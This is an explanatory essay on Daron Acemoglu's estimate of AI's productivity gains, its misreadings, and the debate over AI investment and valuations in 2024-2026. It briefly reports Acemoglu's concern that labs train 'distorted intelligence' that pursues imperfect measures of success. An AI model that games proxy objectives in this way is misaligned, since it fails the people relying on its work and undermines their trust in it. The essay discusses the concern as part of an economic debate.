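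Acemoglu's estimate leaves out AI's effect on science. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Carollo and colleagues cite it as a sign that AI is already speeding up research.

The solution will add almost nothing to GDP directly. Pure mathematics is a tiny share of the economy, so under Hulten's theorem even free proofs would save very little, and engineers were using the equations long before the problem was solved. The economic value would have to come from applying the same abilities to other research. That could happen quickly in software, where a firm can adopt a better algorithm as soon as it has tested it, but more slowly for drugs and materials. Moll and Imas cite the Navier–Stokes result as evidence of an explosion in capabilities, but expect "long and variable lags" before growth responds. Acemoglu's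 omission is still defensible for most physical products up to 2034, though harder to defend for computing.

The result also tests Acemoglu's distinction between easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks. An easy task has a clear measure of success and a simple route to it. The proof had a clear measure, because mathematicians can check it, but no simple route, since nobody had found one despite a $1 million prize. AI's success suggests that a clear measure may be enough, at least where checking takes little effort. That would put some tasks that Acemoglu would have called hard within AI's reach.

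Tasks with no such measure are a better test of his argument, but there is less evidence about them. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Acemoglu argued in June that models still perform badly in much real-world work. He thinks they can't sense the mood of a room or make unexpected connections between fields, and that they fail where human judgment is most valuable.

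These are impressions rather than measurements. Carollo and colleagues report that benchmarks suggest models are steadily improving. But a benchmark needs a way to score answers, so it is weak evidence about tasks that lack one. It is still unclear whether AI will stop improving on such tasks or only improve more slowly.

Acemoglu's estimate would rise only from 0.53% to 0.66% if AI became as good at hard tasks as at easy ones. Better models would raise the estimate more by increasing the share of tasks exposed to AI, because his strict cutoff left out tasks that AI could only half do.

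### What Acemoglu says now

Acemoglu's numbers in 2026 are essentially the same as in 2024. According to Lichtenberg, Acemoglu said in June that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.55% over the next decade, with 5% of tasks profitably automated and GDP 1 to 1.5% higher. The 0.55% is probably his old estimate adjusted for hard-to-learn tasks, which was 0.53% in the published version. The MIT Stone Center's calculator, updated in November, still lists his original four inputs.

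Acemoglu has changed his view of the technology. In July he wrote in an essay, "Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right", that models have advanced far faster than many people expected, himself included. The essay appeared in the first issue of *The Humanist Review of AI*, and Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026) is a Chinese translation. He went further in an August interview, published in Lichtenberg's *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (2026). He said you would need your "head in the sand" to call AI a stochastic parrot (a system that only produces plausible-sounding text), and he praised its mathematical proofs.

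The essay also explains the 5% in a new way. Acemoglu says he expected that by the end of the 2020s AI would be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, which make up about 20% of the work in the US economy, and that firms would automate about a quarter of that work within ten years. In 2024 the 20% came from GPT-4's ratings of what language models could do. If it is now a forecast of what AI will be able to do by 2030, it should rise when models improve faster than expected, but Acemoglu has not changed it.

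His reason is that he sees few applications that firms can easily adopt and that transform how they produce things. He compares AI with speech recognition, which he has used since an injury to his arms in 1997. The program he bought that year, Dragon NaturallySpeaking, was already about 95% accurate. Its maker then changed hands several times. One buyer went bankrupt in a fraud scandal, and later owners turned to medical and business customers. Acemoglu finds speech recognition on personal computers today only slightly better than in 2000, though the underlying technology kept improving.

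The story shows how a technology can advance without its users benefiting, but it is a weak guide to AI as a whole. One company's misfortunes could hold back speech recognition for years, but several large companies now compete to sell AI, and anyone can use a general chatbot without waiting for a specialised product. Acemoglu also points out that only about half of factories and homes used electricity by the 1920s, four decades after the first central power stations. Generative AI has spread faster than that. According to the Harvard tracker, it reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took.

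In the August interview Acemoglu said there isn't much evidence of wide adoption beyond coding. The survey data support him if wide adoption means that most people doing a given task use AI, or that firms have reorganised around it, but contradict him if it means only that some people in most occupations use AI.

He also thinks the industry is building the wrong products. MIT Stone Center reports that he said in an MIT Technology Review article that selling AI agents as replacements for humans is "a losing proposition" and that they should improve what people can do. A separate May interview with the magazine, announced in MIT Stone Center's *Three things in AI to watch, according to a Nobel-winning economist* (2026), covered agents, apps and tech companies' hiring of economists. In June he said huge gains from automation would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence,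 roughly a system that can do almost any mental work a person can), and he doubts that AGI is near.

In October, Acemoglu and the economist Joshua Gans had an exchange about AI, mainly about safety and who should control it. Gans (2026) collected it in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. Acemoglu grants that current models have "impressive capabilities" and that AI could be transformative. But he suspects that labs are training "distorted intelligence", which pursues imperfect measures of success and becomes more likely to fail as people ask more of it. He would confine AI to safe uses. Gans replies that an AI can be both superintelligent and distorted, and that confining it would stop people from finding out what it is good for.

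If Acemoglu is right about the distortion, firms will be slow to trust AI with difficult work, and restrictions on its use would slow them further. Both would lower the profitable share. Gans's objection also matters for the estimate, because many useful applications will probably come from users experimenting.

Acemoglu says that models have far exceeded his expectations and that his estimate still stands. Both can be true only if something else has turned out worse than he expected. If AI can now do 40% of the economy's work instead of 20%, for example, the share of that work that is profitable to automate would have to be 11.5% instead of 23% to leave his estimate unchanged. Slow adoption can't easily explain the gap, because surveys of workers suggest that use has grown faster than he expected. His better defence is that this use adds little to output. He writes in the essay that several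 studies found no significant productivity gain in most firms that adopted AI, and that engineers often spend a lot of time debugging the code it writes. If so, much of the time that workers report saving doesn't lead to more output.

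## Does the estimate show that AI is overhyped or AI companies overvalued?

The estimate shows this only to a limited extent. If Acemoglu is right, forecasts that AI will soon transform economic growth are badly wrong. But share prices depend on profits, which he didn't estimate, and AI companies could take in a lot of money while productivity rises slowly.

### How the number entered the argument over AI spending

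In June 2024 Goldman Sachs sent its clients a report titled "Gen AI: too much spend, too little benefit?". Technology companies and utilities were planning to spend about $1 trillion on data centres, chips and power, and Nathan and Grimberg (2024) asked economists and analysts whether the companies would ever recover the money. Their first interview was with Acemoglu, who explained why he expected AI to add only about 0.5% to productivity and 0.9% to GDP in ten years.

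Acemoglu was much less definite about whether most of the spending would be wasted, telling Nathan he didn't have a "strong prior". He expected some projects to fail and some firms to overestimate their savings, but thought other spending would prepare for the next, more promising phase of the technology. He also pointed out that his own analysis predicts an investment boom, because automation replaces labour with capital. He thought he and Goldman's economists disagreed more about timing than about what AI could eventually do.

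Jim Covello, the bank's head of equity research, was the harsher sceptic in the report. He argued that AI would have to solve very complex problems to justify $1 trillion of spending, and that it wasn't designed to do so.

Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank, replied to Acemoglu directly. He expects AI to automate 25% of all work tasks once firms have fully adopted it, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6%, and he counts the gains from new tasks and from displaced workers finding new jobs. These two differences explain over 80% of the gap between his TFP gain of 9.2% and Acemoglu's 0.53%. But the 9.2% assumes widespread adoption, which Briggs expects to take more than a decade, so the comparison exaggerates their disagreement about the next ten years. His forecast that AI will raise GDP by 6.1% by 2034 allows for slow adoption. It is about seven times Acemoglu's 0.9%, while his TFP figure is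 about seventeen times Acemoglu's.

Some of the press coverage left out the optimistic views in the report. 404 Media ran the headline "Goldman Sachs: AI Is Overhyped, Wildly Expensive, and Unreliable", although Briggs and two of the bank's equity analysts were optimistic. TheWrap suggested that the bank had deliberately put Acemoglu's interview at the top, when asking about returns was "somewhat heretical". A Financial Times column also cited the interview, according to MIT Stone Center's *Financial Times Opinion* (2024). In August, Fortune published a commentary by Acemoglu (2024) under the headline "Markets have overestimated AI-driven productivity gains, says MIT economist". By then his estimate was part of the argument about share prices, although he had calculated it without data on AI companies.

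### Common misreadings

Investors still use the estimate. In February 2026, the investment firm Apollo published *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity*, a table of seven estimates. It correctly gives Acemoglu's result as 0.07 percentage points a year and 0.7% over ten years. But it gives Aghion and Bunel's as 0.2 to 0.4 points a year, which is below both of their main estimates, which are 0.68 points from the task formula and 0.8 to 1.3 points from past technological revolutions. Their full range includes 0.2 to 0.4, but they don't present that as their conclusion. The table therefore makes the two papers look much closer than they are, and the research look more conclusive.

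The same table shows how easy it is to mistake a total for an annual rate. It lists the St. Louis Fed's 1.1% as both the gain per year and the total gain over two to three years, but it is only the total. The same mistake with Acemoglu's 0.66% would give 6.8% after ten years of compounding, which happens to be Aghion and Bunel's estimate.

The "5% of tasks" includes tasks that people keep doing with AI's help, so it also doesn't mean that 5% of jobs will be lost. Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI saves 27% of the labour in 4.6% of the economy, or about 1.2% of all labour. Even if firms turned the whole saving into job cuts, the loss would be far below 5%, not counting anyone who finds new work.

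Another mistake is to apply the estimate to the whole world. *The world this wiki*, a set of notes that a language model compiled from articles in The Economist, has Acemoglu predicting a rise of at most 1 to 2% in "global GDP". His result is for the United States only. Replacing people with AI saves less money where wages are lower, so the same method might well give a smaller number for poorer countries. (Quoting the first draft's 0.71% as his final figure is a more harmless error, since both versions round to 0.7%.)

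Acemoglu's estimate of roughly 0.55% over the next decade is the product of four uncertain inputs, and it covers only savings on existing work. The most important misreading is to treat it as a measurement, as Lichtenberg does in presenting it as what AI "will actually deliver".

In a social media post praising the paper, Cottica (2026) correctly spreads the gain over ten years, at 0.064% a year. But he also takes the paper to support the idea that AI is "just another technology", with "no singularity". A singularity, meaning runaway technological progress, would have to come from AI speeding up science and AI research. Acemoglu left science out of the calculation, so his low result can't be evidence for or against a singularity.

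### Can AI companies do well if productivity barely rises?

Suppose a firm pays $100 in wages for some task, and AI saves it $27, as in Acemoglu's baseline. If AI only helps the worker, the firm's wage bill falls to $73 and it will pay an AI supplier at most the $27 it saves. If AI replaces the worker, the firm can pay the supplier $73 and still be $27 better off. The productivity gain looks the same in both cases, but the supplier's revenue could be almost three times as large in the second.

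The table applies this to all the tasks that Acemoglu expects AI to affect. Wages for these tasks are about 2.5% of GDP (0.046 × 0.535). The table is an illustration rather than a forecast, and it assumes a US economy of roughly $32 trillion a year.

| | Share of US GDP | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wages in the affected tasks | 2.5% | $790 billion |
| The 27% saving, and the most that suppliers could charge if AI only helps workers | 0.66% | $210 billion |
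| The other 73%, and the most they could charge if AI replaces workers and firms keep the saving | 1.8% | $575 billion |

Acemoglu's evidence is closer to the case where AI helps workers than to the case where it replaces them, because people in both of the experiments he uses kept their tasks. The $575 billion is the upper limit, which assumes that AI replaces everyone doing the affected work.

These sums are small next to what companies are investing. In Goldman Sachs' June 2026 podcast *The AI Investment Boom*, Covello mentions companies that each spend $200 billion a year on buildings and equipment. That is about as much as AI would save the whole US economy annually by the end of Acemoglu's decade. Covello's colleague George Lee expects total AI spending of $7 to $8 trillion.

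Suppose the equipment lasts ten years on average and investors want an 8% return. AI companies and their suppliers would then have to earn about $1.1 trillion a year after running costs, which is five times the $210 billion in the table and nearly twice the $575 billion. If Acemoglu's inputs are right, savings on existing American work can't pay for the investment.

That is a reason for doubt, but AI companies also sell abroad, and the United States is only about a quarter of the world economy. If the same share of GDP were available everywhere, the $575 billion would become about $2.3 trillion, although this is too high because wages are lower elsewhere.

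AI companies can also take business from existing companies, for example in advertising, without raising productivity. Lee thinks that all the existing profits they could capture would still be too little to pay back $7 to $8 trillion, and that AI has to create new economic activity, as earlier technologies did. Acemoglu's estimate leaves out new products, so it is little help in judging whether the investment will pay off in the way its defenders expect.

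### Revenue, profits and who keeps the gains

High revenue is compatible with a low productivity gain, but very high profits from replacing workers are not. In the earlier example, a firm pays a supplier $73 for work that used to cost $100. If running the AI costs the supplier $73, including a normal return on its investment, the supplier makes no extra profit and the economy gains $27. If running the AI costs only $20, the supplier makes an extra $53, but the economy gains $80, because $20 of resources now do work that used to take $100 of labour. Investors who expect enormous profits from automating American work are therefore also betting that Acemoglu's estimate is too low.

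AI shares could be overpriced even if Acemoglu's estimate were ten times too low, because productivity could rise a lot without making AI companies profitable. If several suppliers can do the work for $20, competition may push the price down to about $20, and their customers keep the $80 saving. Lee thinks a firm that cuts its costs with AI may have an advantage only until its competitors do the same, after which the gains end up in "consumers' pockets".

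An estimate for the whole economy also doesn't show how profits are divided among AI companies, so an investor can't use it to choose between a chipmaker and a cloud company. Covello says that chipmakers have earned nearly all the profits so far, while the companies that buy the chips, build the models or use them have yet to show a return. He describes the companies developing models as the fastest growing in American history by revenue, and admits that consumers have taken up AI much faster than he expected. But he is still at least as sceptical about the economics as he was in 2024.

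Acemoglu's forecast also covers only ten years, while the price of a share depends on profits long after that. Later profits can justify today's prices only if a company survives to earn them, and companies that have borrowed heavily may not. Covello predicted that large cloud companies would cut their spending if their shares did badly for long enough, but they spent more even though their shares lagged the market.

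The estimate is better evidence against the claim that AI will lift the whole stock market by raising economic growth. Christian Mueller-Glissmann, a strategist at Goldman Sachs, examined this for the 2024 report. According to Nathan and Grimberg's summary, he found that the S&P 500 index of large US companies would give above-average long-term returns only in the most favourable scenario, where AI greatly raises both growth and profitability without causing inflation. An extra 0.07 percentage points of productivity growth a year is far too little for that scenario. So if Acemoglu is right, people who bought US shares in general because they expected an AI growth boom will probably be disappointed. But average or below-average returns do not imply a crash, and share prices have changed a great deal since 2024.

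### The valuation debate in late 2026

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn, caused partly by uncertainty over how much of the investment will turn into future earnings. According to Now Finance's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, the Bank also thinks that shares still look expensive on some measures despite large falls, and that their prices depend heavily on whether technology companies make the profits investors expect from AI.

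Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the companies in the Nasdaq composite, an index with many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November and then recovered part of it. If investors could own the entire $210 billion annual saving from Acemoglu's estimate forever, and valued it at 20 times a year's income, it would be worth $4.2 trillion. That is about as much as the companies lost that week, even though investors learned little in that time about AI's effect on productivity in the 2030s.

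Whether shares look expensive also depends on the measure used. Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026) points out that prices have fallen a lot relative to the earnings forecast for the coming year, particularly for the seven largest technology companies. Relative to average earnings over the past ten years, prices for the S&P 500 are still very high. The first measure is reassuring only if the earnings forecasts are right, which is in doubt. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) accepts that AI may bring large productivity gains but warns that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations".

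Central banks are at least as worried about debt. The Bank of England expects the large cloud companies to issue over $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, and estimates that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments total more than $4 trillion. In the United States, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for AI computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese article on the Federal Reserve's stability report.

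Some of this financing is circular. Chip designers and cloud companies invest in smaller AI firms, which use the money to buy chips or computing from their investors. This makes it hard to tell how much demand comes from outside the industry. The Bank of England suggests that the borrowing may also be pushing up interest rates around the world. Higher rates reduce what future profits are worth today, even if those profits arrive in full.

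Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, gave three ways AI investment could cause trouble, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026): markets may overvalue the returns, profits may come late, or the public may lose trust in the technology. Any of these could happen even if AI eventually raises productivity by several times Acemoglu's estimate.

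### The Economist's criticism of Acemoglu

In August 2026 The Economist published an article about Acemoglu that Il Post's *L'“Economist” contro l'economista più popolare al mondo* (2026) calls exceptionally critical. Much of it was about his older work on why some countries are rich. The magazine also questioned his 2024 AI calculation and cited criticism from Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’*. It reported that Acemoglu conceded he had missed "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

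Acemoglu wrote on X that the article "feels like a hit piece". He had asked the magazine for space to respond, and said he would otherwise publish his answer himself. Leading economists quickly condemned the article and defended him, according to the economics blogger Noah Smith, who has criticised Acemoglu's work for years. Smith thinks most of the article's criticisms are justified, but says one could find similar faults in any top economist's work. Acemoglu's standing in the profession is a poor guide to whether his 0.66% estimate is right, because the estimate depends on inputs that anyone can check.

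In a 2026 paper, Acemoglu and three co-authors argue that countries with low birth rates have grown faster per working-age adult, because a shortage of young workers leads firms to adopt labour-saving technology. Smith's own objection is that it is inconsistent to rely on automation to make up for an ageing population while predicting that AI will hardly raise productivity.

The birth-rate paper conflicts with the AI estimate less than Smith suggests, because the paper covers many technologies over several decades and the estimate covers only AI over ten years. But if a shortage of workers makes firms automate more, AI should become profitable in more tasks as the American population ages, and Acemoglu's 23% doesn't allow for that.

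The concession about agents is more important because an agent can take over a whole task, while a chatbot mostly helps people with tasks they still do themselves. Agents would therefore move the economy from the $210 billion case towards the $575 billion one, and suppliers could earn much more even if the saving per task stayed at 27%. Agents would probably also increase the number of tasks AI can do, which would raise the productivity estimate.
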